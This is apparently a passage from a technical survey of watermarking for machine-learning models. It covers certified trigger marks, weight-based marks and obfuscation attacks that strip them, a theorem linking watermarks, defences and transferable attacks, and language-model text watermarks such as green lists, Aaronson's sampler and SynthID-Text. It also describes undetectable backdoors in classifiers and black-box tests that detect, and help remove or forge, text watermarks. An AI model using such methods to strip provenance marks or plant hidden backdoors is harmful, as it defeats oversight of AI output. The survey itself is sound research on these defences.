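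### What the certificate leaves open

The certificate guarantees that copies close to the marked model score highly, but not that independent models score low. Bansal and colleagues assume that a high score implies ownership. Their text-overlay triggers all have the same label, so the previous section's calculation for randomly chosen labels does not apply to them.

Jiang, Fang and Gong provide some evidence on uniqueness. They trained 50 independent CIFAR-10 models and checked them against 100 triggers chosen using Adi and colleagues' method. No model matched more than 16% of the triggers in the median check, well below the 51% threshold. But finding no false alarms among 50 models is consistent, at 95% confidence, with a false-alarm rate as high as 6%. The test was also limited to models with the same architecture and training data.

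The certificate does not cover undetectability. A suspect could easily notice photographs with text printed over them, and the proof does not address whether someone with the weights could recognise a model trained with noise.

Ngo, Chattopadhyay and Maitra (2025), in *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks*, prove a form of undetectability for a different kind of mark. A separate program runs alongside the classifier and changes its label only when an image contains a valid digital signature. Someone limited to queries cannot find the mark without the signing key, and fine-tuning the classifier does not affect it. The proof does not cover a thief who has the code and could delete the extra program. Ngo and colleagues also say that the mark does not protect against distillation.

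### Later certificates

*IPCert* takes a separate vote on each trigger instead of a median over whole scores. If a share a of the noisy copies give the chosen label and at most a share b give any other label, the vote cannot change while the weights move by less than (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(a) − Φ⁻¹(b)). With σ = 1, a = 90% and b = 10%, this limit is 1.28. On CIFAR-10, every trigger kept its label up to a distance of 1.25, whereas the median method could lose a large share of them beyond 0.75. Fine-tuning still moves the weights much farther than 1.25.

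*Dimension-independent Certified Neural Network Watermarks via Mollifier Smoothing* (Ren, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) extends certificates to other measures of distance, such as the largest change to any single weight. Randomized smoothing gives no useful guarantee of that kind for large networks.

Qi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Cert-LAS*, certify ownership checks for text-to-image generators. The owner keeps an unmarked generator private, uses it as a classifier, and trains the public version so that its pictures for "a photo of a cat" still look like cats but the classifier slightly favours "dog". To check a suspect generator, a judge adds noise to its weights, generates pictures and tests whether the classifier makes this mistake more often than for an unmarked generator. The mistake rate was 100% for the marked generator and 12.5% for the unmarked one.

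Cert-LAS adds more noise to the layers that fine-tuning usually changes most, which raised the certified radius from 0.81 to 1.48. These figures are multiples of the noise level, so they can't be compared with the radii of Bansal and colleagues. If every layer had the average noise level of 0.01, a radius of 1.48 would be a Euclidean distance of only about 0.015.

In experiments, the noisy check still had a detection rate of 96.5% after deliberate changes of length 0.8. Without noise, detection fell to zero at a length of 0.2. A judge who can only query the suspect model therefore has little protection against a targeted attack, although the check without noise still detected the mark after ordinary fine-tuning.

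Qi and colleagues also checked 11 unmarked generators, and the highest rate was 31.2%, below the 42.6% threshold. Their statistical test accounts for chance differences between pictures but not for differences between independently trained generators, so the evidence for uniqueness depends on this small sample.

### Marks read directly from the weights

Other schemes store a message in the classifier's weights instead of using triggers. *Hashed Watermark as a Filter* (Yao, Song and Jin, 2025) describes the first such scheme. The owner averages selected weights into a list w of k numbers and draws a secret matrix K with k rows and n columns. Multiplying w by K gives n numbers, one for each bit of the message. During training, a penalty pushes each number above zero for a 1 and below zero for a 0.

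This design does not provide uniqueness, because a forger can fit a key to a finished model. To make the model appear to contain any message they like, they can use w as the column of K for each 1 in the message and −w for each 0. Yao and colleagues prevent this by computing the message from the key with a hash function, so changing the key also changes the message. They also use the message to select which weights carry the mark, which makes it harder for a thief to find and overwrite those weights.

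These schemes look for the mark at fixed positions in the network. Yan, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking White-Box Watermarks on Deep Learning Models under Neural Structural Obfuscation*, exploited this by inserting dummy neurons, such as groups whose contributions cancel out. They then shuffled and rescaled the neurons to hide the additions. This defeated nine published schemes without training or loss of accuracy. The attack would not affect a trigger check through queries, because it leaves the network's outputs unchanged.

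The damage can be reversed. Jiang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Neural Structural Obfuscation Can't Kill White-Box Watermarks for Good!*, run test inputs through the altered network to find neurons that are inactive, redundant or cancel each other out. They remove or merge these neurons and adjust every later layer that uses their output. This recovered the marks in all their tests on convolutional networks, a common type of image classifier, without needing the original model. The method does not carry these corrections through attention layers or layer normalization, which are standard parts of transformers, so the results don't show whether such marks can be recovered in transformers.

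## A theorem on which classification tasks can be watermarked

Certificates like the one by Bansal and colleagues apply to one marked network at a time. Głuch and colleagues ask which classification tasks allow a watermark at all, whatever the model or training method. They prove that every learnable task has at least one of a watermark, a defence against misleading queries, and an attack that fools every defender. The theorem is very general, but its guarantees are weak and hold only against adversaries much smaller than the owner.

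### The formal definition

A learning task consists of a source D of random n-bit inputs and a correct labelling h, which gives each input one of two labels. Nobody knows h at the start, but anyone can draw random inputs with their correct labels. The error of a classifier f, written err(f), is the probability that it mislabels a random input from D.

The theorem measures computing power by circuit size. A circuit is a network of logic gates, each of which combines two bits, and its size is the number of gates. A circuit cannot read more training examples than it has gates, so limiting its size also limits its data. The owner has a circuit of size S_A, and the adversary has one of size at most S_B.

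To check for a watermark, the owner trains a marked classifier f and prepares a list x of q secret queries. The suspect receives the queries and a full description of f, and returns a list y of answers. The owner computes err(x, y), the share of answers that are wrong. If this share is at most 2ε, where ε is the error rate the owner accepts in the marked model, the suspect passes. Otherwise, the suspect fails and the owner treats it as a copy.

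A watermark must meet four conditions:

| Property | Condition | Who it applies to | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | err(f) ≤ ε | the marked model | at least l |
| Uniqueness | err(x, y) ≤ 2ε | some suspect of size S_A | at least c |
| Unremovability | err(x, y) ≤ 2ε | every suspect of size S_B or less | at most s |
| Undetectability | the suspect reports a test almost equally often for x and for q random inputs | every suspect of size S_B or less | rates differ by at most s/2 |

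The definition also requires s to be smaller than c, so that the independent learner passes more often than the thief.

The undetectability condition concerns only the queries, and the abstract trigger images of Adi and colleagues would not meet it. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, hidden behaviour inside a classifier can also be undetectable to any efficient observer. However, *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, 2024) shows that a defender can sometimes provably remove a backdoor without detecting it.

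### How weak is uniqueness?

Głuch and colleagues' formal definition of uniqueness requires only that *some* suspect of size S_A can pass the check, so it would still hold if every other independently trained model failed. Their informal description is stronger, roughly that no independently trained model ever fails.

The suspect that passes does not have to behave like an ordinary classifier either. It receives the whole list of queries before answering, so it can check them for signs of a test and adjust its answers. The formal definition does not forbid it from using f.

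Unremovability applies to every suspect of size S_B or less, including one that ignores f and trains honestly on its own data. The definition therefore requires the same likelihood of failure for a small innocent learner as for a small thief. In effect, the check separates suspects by their computing power, and only indirectly by whether they copied anything.

### Defences and transferable attacks

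In an *adversarial defence*, the defender trains a classifier f and gives it to an attacker, who sends back q queries. The defender then decides whether to raise an alarm. The defence has three conditions:

- **Correctness:** f has error at most ε.
- **Completeness:** the defender usually raises no alarm when the queries are ordinary random inputs.
- **Soundness:** no attacker within the size limit can often make f err on more than 7ε of the queries without setting off the alarm.

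The defender doesn't need to answer misleading queries correctly. Noticing them is enough.

A *transferable attack* produces queries that no defender within a size limit can tell from ordinary inputs, and every such defender answers more than a fraction 2ε of them wrongly. The attacker never sees the defender's model. Such an attack is an idealised form of the false ownership claims that Liu and colleagues tested, in which images prepared in advance misled models trained later.

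Watermarks and transferable attacks are closely related. Suppose an owner has secret queries that small suspects can neither answer well nor recognise. The queries are a watermark if a larger independent learner can answer them, and a transferable attack if no learner can.

### The three-way theorem

Let S be a size limit, and suppose circuits of size around √S/log S can learn the task to error ε. The theorem states that at least one row of this table then holds, where "small" means of lower order than √S/log S.

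| What exists | Size of the party using it | Opponents covered | Guaranteed probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark | S | small suspects | marked model is accurate: at least 42%; some independent learner passes: at least 88%; thief passes: at most 79% |
| Defence | about S | small attackers | no alarm on ordinary queries: at least 54%; attack succeeds unnoticed: at most 46% |
| Transferable attack | S | defenders of size S | defender answers badly: at least 12.5% |

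These probabilities are too weak for practical use. A thief may pass the watermark check 79% of the time, so passing is poor evidence of innocence. The proof also allows a small suspect to tell secret queries from ordinary ones with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. A defender who ignored the queries and flipped a fair coin would score 50% on both of the defence's measures, only four percentage points worse than the theorem guarantees.

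More than one of the three can exist for the same task. Which of them exist can also change with the input length n, because the proof treats each length separately.

The proof sets up a game between a marker, who wants a watermark, and a remover:

1. The marker produces a classifier f and a list of secret queries. A fair coin decides whether the remover receives these queries or a list of random inputs. The remover returns its answers and says whether it thinks it is being tested.
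2. On secret queries, the remover wins by answering well, with at most 2ε wrong, or by reporting a test. On random inputs, it has to answer well and report no test. It also wins if f has error above ε.
3. Each player chooses among finitely many small circuits, possibly at random. The game is zero-sum, meaning that one player's gain is the other's loss. By von Neumann's minimax theorem it therefore has a value, which is the remover's chance of winning when both sides play as well as possible.
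4. If the value is at least 19/24, the remover's best strategy gives a defence. The defender trains f and runs this strategy on any queries it receives. It raises an alarm if the strategy reports a test or disagrees with f on more than 3ε of the queries.
5. If the value is below 19/24, small suspects cannot reliably answer the marker's queries or recognise them. The queries then form a watermark if some circuit of size S can answer them well, and a transferable attack if none can.

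The defence in step 4 works because the errors add up to less than the limit of 7ε. If the strategy's answers have error at most 2ε and f differs from them on at most a 3ε fraction of the queries, then f has error at most 5ε.

Step 5 leaves a gap. According to the theorem, a transferable attack stays hidden from defenders of size S, but only small circuits took part in the game. The proof therefore shows only that the queries are hidden from small observers.

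### How small must the adversary be?

The square root comes from the size of the circuit needed to play a random strategy. The best strategy in the game may be a random mixture of a huge number of circuits, but Lipton and Young showed that a mixture of about s·log s circuits, each of size s, does nearly as well. A single circuit containing them all needs about s² gates, ignoring logarithms. The owner must be able to play this mixture, so the theorem covers only opponents of size s, roughly the square root of the owner's size.

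**Example – an owner with a trillion gates**

If S = 10^12, then √S is a million and the natural logarithm of S is about 27.6, so √S/log S is about 36,000. The theorem requires the adversary's size to grow more slowly than √S/log S, so the watermark is guaranteed only against adversaries with well below 36,000 gates. This estimate ignores constant factors, which the theorem does not specify. With base-2 logarithms, the figure would be about 25,000.

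The suspect must also be able to read what the owner sends, so the theorem assumes that √S/log S is at least of the order of the number of bits needed to describe the model and the queries. The network that Bansal and colleagues marked has about 11 million weights. At 32 bits each, they take about 350 million bits to describe, so the owner would need roughly 3 × 10^20 gates for the theorem to apply, again ignoring constants.

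The limit on the adversary is also low compared with the computation used in known attacks. The theorem assumes that circuits of size around √S/log S can learn the task, and covers only adversaries whose circuits are of a lower order than that. If learning takes this much computation, the guarantee excludes any adversary who uses a fixed share of the training computation. One example is the removal attack by Shafieinejad and colleagues, which took about 30% of the training time with access to the weights.

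Głuch and colleagues also draw a rule of thumb for defenders. If a defence exists against an attacker with a computing budget of T, a budget of about T² is enough to build one. They suggest that if a procedure with this budget fails, that is evidence of a transferable attack. But the theorem only concerns the best possible strategy, so the failure of whichever procedure somebody happened to try is weak evidence.

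Finding the best strategy is a separate problem. When s is 36,000, the proof's bound allows about 2^1,600,000 different circuits, far too many to search. Głuch and colleagues propose using approximate methods for solving large games, with neural networks in place of circuits, but report no experiments. For a task such as labelling CIFAR-10 photographs, the theorem does not establish which of the three exists.

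### An explicit watermark

Some tasks allow a watermark that the owner can construct. The example uses the *VC-dimension*, which measures how flexible a class of labellings is by the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. When the VC-dimension is d, roughly d/ε random examples are enough to learn a labelling to error ε.

The task has N = 100d² equally likely points. The correct labelling makes exactly d of them positive and the rest negative. The class of all such labellings has VC-dimension d, because any d points can have any combination of labels, but d + 1 points cannot all be positive.

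The owner makes the watermark in three steps:

1. Draw around d/ε labelled examples and choose q of the positive ones at random as triggers, where q is around 1/ε.
2. Train f to label the triggers negative and to match the examples everywhere else.
3. Flip a fair coin to decide whether to send the triggers or q random points.

The coin flip prevents a suspect from passing by reversing f's answers. Reversal would work if the suspect always received triggers, since f mislabels every trigger, but it would make almost all answers on random points wrong.

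Because of the coin flip, the check catches even an unaltered copy only about half the time. A thief who returns f's answers unchanged fails on the triggers but passes on the random points. A thief's chance of passing is proved to be at most 56%, while an independent learner is supposed to pass at least 98% of the time.

These figures apply to suspects of at most d/100 gates and to ε between 10,000/d and 1/8. The proof of undetectability needs no cryptographic assumption. A suspect this small can read at most d/100 examples, and those examples almost certainly include none of the triggers. If h is a random labelling from the class, the triggers then look like any other random points.

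The same task also has an adversarial defence, because Głuch and colleagues construct one for every task of bounded VC-dimension. It works even against attackers with unlimited computing power. The defender trains f, then runs an earlier algorithm that can decline to label suspicious queries, and raises an alarm if the fraction declined exceeds two-thirds of ε. The watermark and the defence can coexist because the defence needs a circuit large enough to learn the task, while the watermark holds only against suspects whose circuits are too small to learn it.

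### Rare positives and the uniqueness proof

The proof of uniqueness for this watermark has a mistake. In the proof, an independent learner draws around d/ε examples and reaches an average error of at most ε. The next step is to treat the triggers as random points and conclude that the learner will get at most a 2ε fraction of them wrong.

But low average error does not guarantee low error on the triggers. Every trigger is positive, and only one point in 100d is positive. A classifier that labels everything negative therefore has an average error of 1/(100d), far below ε, but gets every trigger wrong.

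The triggers look random to someone who doesn't know the correct labels, which is why the undetectability argument works. But a classifier's mistakes depend on those labels.

**Example – an innocent learner fails the check**

Let d be 10 billion, so that N is 10^22, and let ε be 1%. The owner draws 200d/ε examples, or 2 × 10^14. About 200 of them are positive, and the owner uses 100 of these as triggers.

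An independent learner draws the same number of examples and also gets about 200 positives. The chance that any of them is a trigger is about 2 in a million. An ordinary classifier trained on this data labels all 100 triggers negative, so its error on them is 100%, above the 2% limit. It passes only when the coin flip selects random points, which happens 50% of the time, so it passes no more often than a thief with an unaltered copy.

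To pass on the triggers, an ordinary learner must have seen nearly all the positive points. This takes about 100d²·ln(1/(2ε)) examples, which fits a budget of around d/ε only when ε is about 1/d or smaller. The watermark needs ε above 10,000/d. The argument as written therefore fails throughout that range unless the constant hidden in "around d/ε" is more than a million, and even then it works for only part of the range.

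Because the definition is so weak, a different argument can still prove part of the result. Uniqueness requires only one suspect that passes, and that suspect may use the queries to detect a test. Suppose it compares them with the positive points in its own training data. If any query matches, it answers "positive" to all of them, and otherwise it answers "negative" to all of them.

**Example – a suspect that recognises the test**

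If d stays at 10 billion but ε falls to 0.0005%, the owner uses 200,000 triggers and draws 4 × 10^17 examples. A suspect who draws as many examples sees about 8 of the triggers on average and has about a 0.03% chance of seeing none. Only about one in 5 million random lists of 200,000 points contains a positive. The suspect therefore passes more than 99.9% of checks.

The expected number of familiar triggers is proportional to 1/(ε²d), so this method works only while ε is at most about 1/√d. For much larger ε, no suspect with a budget of around d/ε can pass reliably if h is a random labelling from the class. Almost none of the queries are familiar to the suspect, so it cannot tell the two cases apart, and answers that suit one case are wrong in the other.

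The watermark therefore meets the formal definition for ε between 10,000/d and about 1/√d, a range that exists only when d is more than about 100 million. For ε between about 1/√d and 1/8, uniqueness fails. Even where uniqueness holds, an ordinary independent classifier fails every time the owner sends triggers. The proof of the three-way theorem doesn't use this example, so the mistake doesn't affect it.

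### An encrypted task that fools every defender

The theorem's third option, a transferable attack, is necessary only if some task has neither a watermark nor a defence. Głuch and colleagues use cryptography to construct a task with a transferable attack.

The underlying task is easy. The inputs are points on a circle, and a secret line through the centre separates the positive points from the negative ones. Anyone can estimate the line from around 1/ε labelled points.

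Half the inputs are ordinary points and the other half are encrypted. The encryption is *fully homomorphic*, which means anyone can compute on encrypted data without decrypting it and get an encrypted result. A learner can therefore estimate the line from the ordinary points and use it to compute encrypted labels for the encrypted ones. Each input includes the public key, so anyone can encrypt new points.

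The attacker estimates the line, picks points very close to it, and encrypts them. It then mixes them with ordinary random points in the usual proportion. The defender cannot tell that the encrypted points are unusual, because all encrypted points look alike to an efficient observer.

The defender mislabels many of the encrypted points because it has limited data. A defender with at most 1/(100ε²) gates can locate the line only to within around ε², while the attacker's points lie in a band of width around ε. The defender therefore mislabels a fraction of about 10ε of the encrypted points. These make up half the queries, so the overall error is about 5ε, which is above the limit of 2ε. The full proof shows that the attack succeeds at least 90% of the time.

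The task needs ordinary points so that the attacker can find out where the line is, and encrypted points because the defender would otherwise notice that the queries cluster around the line.

The attacker needs about 1,000/ε^1.3 gates. With these constants, that is fewer than the defender has only if ε is below about 7 × 10^-8.

The example also differs from the tasks in the theorem, which assumes that each input has one correct label out of two. Encryption is randomised, so an encrypted input has many valid encrypted labels. Strictly speaking, the example therefore shows that transferable attacks exist in a slightly broader setting than the theorem's.

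The encryption is secure if it is hard to find short vectors in general lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. The quantum attack that Anthropic published in November 2026 does not affect this assumption. It applies to lattices with special algebraic structure, and Anthropic found no better attack on unstructured ones, according to the Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026).

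Transferable attacks necessarily have some link to cryptography. Głuch and colleagues prove that any task with such an attack provides two distributions that are easy to sample and statistically far apart, but that circuits within a size limit cannot distinguish. In standard cryptography, such a pair is enough to build a pseudorandom generator, which stretches a short random string into a long one that looks random. It is unclear whether the pair is enough here, because sampling from these distributions requires examples from the learning task.

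## Text marks that favour certain tokens

The simplest watermarks for language models use a key to choose which tokens to make more likely. Many later schemes adapt the one in *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023).

### Green lists

Before each draw, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a score called a logit. A token's probability is proportional to e raised to its logit. The watermark changes these scores in four steps:

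1. Compute a keyed hash of the previous token. A hash function turns any input into a random-looking number, and the key makes that number unpredictable to outsiders.
2. Use the number to seed a random number generator, which splits the vocabulary into a green list and a red list. The green list contains a fixed share γ of the tokens, such as half.
3. Add a constant δ to the logit of every green token.
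4. Convert the logits to probabilities and draw the next token.

With δ = 2, step 3 multiplies the weight of each green token by about 7.4. If two tokens are equally likely and only one is green, the green token's probability rises from 50% to 88%. The effect is much smaller when the model has little choice. If "Obama" has a 99% probability after "Barack" but is red, and every alternative is green, its probability falls only to 93%. Kirchenbauer and colleagues also describe a stricter version that never uses red tokens, but it would rule out "Obama" half the time.

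To check a text, the owner recomputes the green list at each position and counts the green tokens. This takes the key and the text, but not the model or the prompt.

### The test and its assumptions

Someone who writes without knowing the lists should use green tokens at a rate of about γ. If G of the T tokens in a text are green, the test statistic is

z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ)).

This is the number of standard deviations by which the count exceeds its expected value.

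**Example – 130 green tokens out of 200**

Half the vocabulary is green, so an unmarked text of 200 tokens should contain about 100 green ones. The standard deviation is √(200 × 0.5 × 0.5), or about 7.07. A count of 130 gives z = 30/7.07, or about 4.2. On a bell curve, the chance of a value this high is about 1 in 90,000. The exact binomial calculation gives about 1 in 75,000.

Kirchenbauer and colleagues use a threshold of z = 4, which gives a false-alarm rate of about 3 in 100,000. A university that checked a million human-written essays should still expect about 30 false alarms.

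They set γ to one half and δ to 2 and generated texts of 200 tokens with OPT-1.3B, a small open language model. The marked texts contained 159.5 green tokens on average, and the test detected 98.4% of them. The marked texts it missed were mostly low-entropy, typically passages the model had memorised from human writing.

The false-alarm calculation assumes that the writer does not know the lists and that the colours behave like independent coin flips. Repetition breaks the second assumption, because a token's colour depends only on the key, the token and the one before it. If "Obama" is green after "Barack" once, it is green every time the pair appears.

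**Example – a song with a refrain**

A person writes a song with 100 tokens of verse and a ten-token refrain that appears ten times. If 8 of the refrain's 10 token pairs are green, the refrain contributes 80 green tokens and the verses about 50, for a total of about 130. The formula puts the chance of 130 or more green tokens at 1 in 90,000, but the real chance over random keys is about 4%.

Counting each pair only once fixes this. The song then has 58 green tokens out of 110, and z is about 0.6. Hashing several previous tokens instead of one also helps, because longer sequences repeat less often. But replacing one word then changes the lists for several later positions, so editing damages the mark more easily.

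### Why the bias is detectable

Kirchenbauer and colleagues aim for a mark that human readers cannot see. This is a weaker goal than undetectability, which has to hold against any efficient statistical test.

With a fixed key, the mark favours the same tokens after the same context in every reply, so anyone who can collect enough replies can measure the distortion. Averaging over keys doesn't remove it. Suppose a token has a probability of 90% and its only alternative has the opposite colour. With δ = 2, its probability is 98.5% when it is green and 54.9% when it is red. The average is about 77%, so unlikely tokens become more common overall.

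### Aaronson's sampling rule

While working at OpenAI, the theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson devised a way to remove the distortion of the average completely. He explained the method in an interview with the podcast AXRP (2023).

For each candidate token i, a keyed pseudorandom function produces a number r_i between 0 and 1. Its input is the candidate and the few tokens before it. If the model gives token i probability p_i, the sampler chooses the token with the largest value of

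r_i^(1/p_i).

For example, suppose one token has probability 75% and r = 0.6, and another has probability 25% and r = 0.8. The sampler chooses the first token, because 0.6^(1/0.75) ≈ 0.51 is larger than 0.8^(1/0.25) ≈ 0.41. If the second token had r = 0.9, its value would be 0.9^(1/0.25) ≈ 0.66, and the sampler would choose it instead. An unlikely token needs an r very close to 1 to be chosen.

If the r values are random, the rule selects each token with exactly the right probability. The quantity −ln(r_i)/p_i can be treated as a waiting time that follows an exponential distribution with rate p_i, and the largest r_i^(1/p_i) corresponds to the shortest wait. Among several independent exponential waits, each one finishes first with probability proportional to its rate. The rates add up to 1, so the rule selects token i with probability p_i.

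The chosen tokens tend to have high r values, which the owner can recompute from the text and the key. The detection score is the sum of ln(1/(1 − r)) over the text. Unmarked text scores 1 per token on average. If the model always chose between two equally likely tokens, marked text would average 1.5 per token. Over 200 tokens, the expected scores would be 300 for marked text and 200 for unmarked text, a gap of about seven standard deviations of the unmarked score.

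Watermarks take more tokens to detect in less varied text. Aaronson told AXRP that the required length grows with 1/h² and with log(1/α), where h is the average entropy per token and α is the acceptable error rate. Halving the entropy therefore quadruples the length. In *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism*, Aaronson said that a few hundred tokens were enough for a reasonable signal in OpenAI's prototype.

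The weakness is again repetition. The same context always produces the same r values, so, as *Mark My Words* (2023) points out, a given key and prompt always produce the same text. Aaronson suggested mixing in some ordinary random sampling, which weakens the mark.

### A fixed sequence of random numbers

*Robust Distortion-free Watermarks for Language Models* (Kuditipudi, Thickstun and colleagues, 2023) found that the bias from hashing earlier tokens was clearly noticeable for some prompts, such as a request for a list of 20 films. The paper's scheme replaces the hash with a long list of random numbers that the owner and the detector share, and the sampler uses one number for each token.

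One version uses Aaronson's rule to turn the numbers into tokens. Another arranges the tokens along a line from 0 to 1 in a secret order, giving each a segment as long as its probability. The sampler chooses the token whose segment contains the next number on the list. High numbers therefore correspond to tokens late in the order, and the detector tests for this correlation.

The detector tries to align the text with every part of the list, allowing for inserted and deleted tokens. With Aaronson's rule, it could still find the mark in 35 tokens of text from two open models after random edits to 40–50% of the tokens. The mark was much weaker in ordinary chatbot answers, which have less entropy. Only about 25% of the answers from Alpaca-7B, a model trained to follow instructions, were detectable at the 1% significance level.

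Kuditipudi and colleagues call the scheme *distortion-free*, meaning that a single response, averaged over all possible keys, has exactly the same distribution as an unmarked one. But a real model uses one key for many responses, and the definition doesn't restrict how those responses relate to one another.

**Example – one reply hides the mark and ten reveal it**

Suppose a model answers "yes" or "no" with equal probability. To watermark it, we draw a secret key uniformly at random between 0 and 1, and the model answers "yes" if the key is below 0.5. Averaged over keys, the model still answers "yes" half the time, so someone without the key cannot tell from one reply whether it is marked.

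If the model uses the same number for every reply, ten replies will be identical. An unmarked model gives ten identical replies with a probability of only 1 in 512. A distinguisher that outputs "marked" when all ten match has an advantage of about 0.499, out of a maximum of 0.5.

To avoid this, the scheme starts at a random point in the list for each response, but this only delays the problem. A list of n numbers has n starting points, so one prompt can produce at most n different texts. Repeats appear after roughly √n responses. For n = 256, the chance of a duplicate among 20 responses is more than 50%.

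Overlaps between stretches of the list also matter, so n has to grow faster than mT² to make T responses of up to m tokens nearly indistinguishable from unmarked ones. For a million responses of 500 tokens, mT² is 5 × 10^14. The detector searches the whole list, so its running time also grows with n. *Distortion-free Watermarks are not Truly Distortion-free under Watermark Key Collisions* (2024) argues more broadly that such guarantees fail once a scheme reuses its keys.

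### A key as long as the text

Abdalla and Vershynin (2025), in *LLM Watermarking Using Mixtures and Statistical-to-Computational Gaps*, return to coloured tokens but remove the distortion. At each position, the scheme does the following:

1. Split the vocabulary at random into two colours of equal size.
2. Pair the most likely token of one colour with the most likely token of the other, the second with the second, and so on.
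3. Flip a coin to choose which colour to favour.
4. In each pair, move probability from the other token to the favoured one. The amount is the smaller of the two probabilities.

**Example – moving probability between four tokens**

Tokens A, B, C and D have probabilities of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%. A and D are blue, and B and C are orange. The scheme pairs A with B and C with D, then moves probability to the token of the favoured colour in each pair: 30 percentage points in the first pair and 10 in the second. If the coin favours blue, the probabilities become 70%, 0%, 10% and 20%. If it favours orange, they become 10%, 60%, 30% and 0%. The average of the two cases is the original distribution.

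The secret key records the favoured colour of every token at every position, with fresh random choices each time. A marked text therefore has exactly the same distribution as an unmarked one, so even an observer with unlimited computing power can't tell them apart without the key. Zhao and colleagues' observation that such an observer can find any text mark concerns short keys that the owner reuses, so it doesn't contradict this result.

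The detector counts favoured tokens. Each position has fresh colours, so repeated phrases do not cause the problem they cause for green lists, and the false-alarm bound holds for any text written independently of the key. For 200 tokens and a false-alarm limit of 1 in 90,000, the detector requires 134 favoured tokens, slightly more than the 130 in the earlier example.

The guarantee of detecting marked text is much weaker. If the most likely token has a probability of 50% on average, the theorem guarantees detection only for texts of more than 36,500 tokens at the same false-alarm limit. Detection may work on far shorter texts, because the proof uses a conservative constant of 1/20, but Abdalla and Vershynin report no experiments on this.

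The length of the key is the larger obstacle. Each new response needs a new key, and detection requires knowing which key to try. If the owner reuses a key, the first token of every response is biased towards the same colours, and an outsider can detect the pattern by comparing responses. Inserting or deleting a token also misaligns the rest of the text with the key. Abdalla and Vershynin suggest repeating a shorter key and accepting some loss of quality.

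They call their closed-model scheme undetectable, but distinguish this in a footnote from the cryptographic property of that name. The scheme by Christ, Gunn and Zamir, covered in the next section, has the cryptographic property, which holds even when an outsider can request many responses under one short key.

### Can outsiders tell that a model is marked?

Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Detection of Language Model Watermarks*, presented at the ICLR conference in 2025, tested this in practice. Their outsider can only send prompts and read replies. They designed a statistical test for each of three families of watermark:

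- **Green-list schemes** favour words according to the last few tokens, but not according to anything earlier. The test varies both parts of the context separately and checks whether the model's preferences follow only the recent part.
- **Fixed-sequence schemes**, such as the one by Kuditipudi and colleagues, can give only a limited number of replies to one prompt. The test counts how many different replies appear.
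- **Cached schemes** keep a record of recent contexts and switch the mark off when one recurs, to avoid repeating the same bias. The test compares the model's choices before and after a context enters the record.

The fixed-sequence test is the easiest to check by calculation. Given the same open-ended prompt 1,000 times, an unmarked model should produce 1,000 different replies. A model marked using a list of 256 numbers is expected to produce only 251, and one using 2,048 numbers about 791.

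These tests were run on seven open models with 7 to 70 billion weights, from the Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral, Yi and Qwen families. The table counts combinations of a model and a watermark setting. A combination is listed as detected if the median p-value over repeated runs was below 5%. The p-value is the chance of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the model does not have that kind of mark.

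| Family | Combinations tested | Combinations detected |
|---|---|---|
| Green list | 56 | 54 |
| Fixed sequence | 14 | 14 |
| Cached | 21 | 21 |

Both misses were on Qwen2-7B. Individual runs can also fail when the median result is significant. On Llama 2 13B, one green-list setting gave a significant result in only 54% of runs, and one cached setting in 56%. On unmarked models, each test gave a false alarm in at most 10% of runs. At 2024 prices for OpenAI's GPT-4o, the green-list test would have cost less than $3 and the others less than $1.

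Gloaguen and colleagues note that someone who knows which kind of mark a model has can remove or forge it more easily, or switch to an unmarked model.

The tests found no mark in GPT-4, Claude 3 or Gemini 1.0 Pro, but those models could still have used a different kind of scheme that all three tests missed.

Simple attempts to hide a mark had mixed results. Switching it off for every second reply left almost all the marks detectable. Switching it off at random for 5% of tokens hid the 2,048-number sequence, but not the 256-number one. Another attempt used Aaronson's rule only after a stretch of text with enough entropy, an idea from Christ, Gunn and Zamir. This made the mark harder for both the owner and the outsider to detect, though the outsider's ability fell faster.

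### SynthID-Text

Google has used a watermark of this general kind on a large scale. Google DeepMind announced it in May 2024 in *Watermarking AI-generated text and video with SynthID*, and Dathathri, See and colleagues described the method in *Nature* that October in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*. Google also made the tool open source (Axios, *Google DeepMind open sources its AI text watermarking tool*, 2024).

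SynthID-Text chooses each token through a knockout tournament:

1. Hash the last four tokens with the key to get a random seed.
2. Use the seed to give every token in the vocabulary a 0 or a 1 for each round.
3. Draw candidate tokens from the model's own distribution. A token can appear more than once.
4. Pair the candidates at random. In each pair, the one with the higher score for that round goes through, and ties are settled at random.
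5. Repeat with new scores until one candidate is left, and add it to the text.

The experiments generally used 30 rounds. Running them all would need 2^30 candidates, about a billion, but the sampler can compute their effect on the probabilities directly.

**Example – a tournament with one round**

In a simple example, two tokens are equally likely, and the first scores 1 while the second scores 0. The sampler draws two candidates and keeps the one with the higher score. A quarter of the time both candidates are the first token, a quarter of the time both are the second, and half the time there is one of each and the sampler keeps the first. The first token's probability is therefore 75%. With the scores reversed it would be 25%, so the average over random scores is still 50%.

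To check a text, the detector recomputes the scores and averages them over all tokens and rounds. The average should be about 0.5 for unmarked text and higher for marked text. Adding rounds strengthens the evidence, but each round uses up some of the available entropy, so later rounds add less evidence.

Dathathri and colleagues prove that a tournament with two candidates per match preserves the probability of each token, averaged over random seeds. The sampler extends this guarantee to a whole response by skipping the mark whenever a four-token context has already occurred. If it stores contexts across K responses, the guarantee covers those K responses together. A larger K makes the mark harder to detect and takes more computation.

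Most of the experiments used K = 1, so the sampler cleared its record of contexts after each response. The guarantee then covers one response at a time, and the researchers acknowledge that responses to the same prompt become less varied. This is the same gap between distortion-free and undetectable as in the yes-or-no example. Gloaguen and colleagues confirmed that the gap matters in practice when their green-list test, slightly adjusted, detected SynthID-Text on Google's open model Gemma-7B. The median p-value over 100 runs rounded to 0.000.

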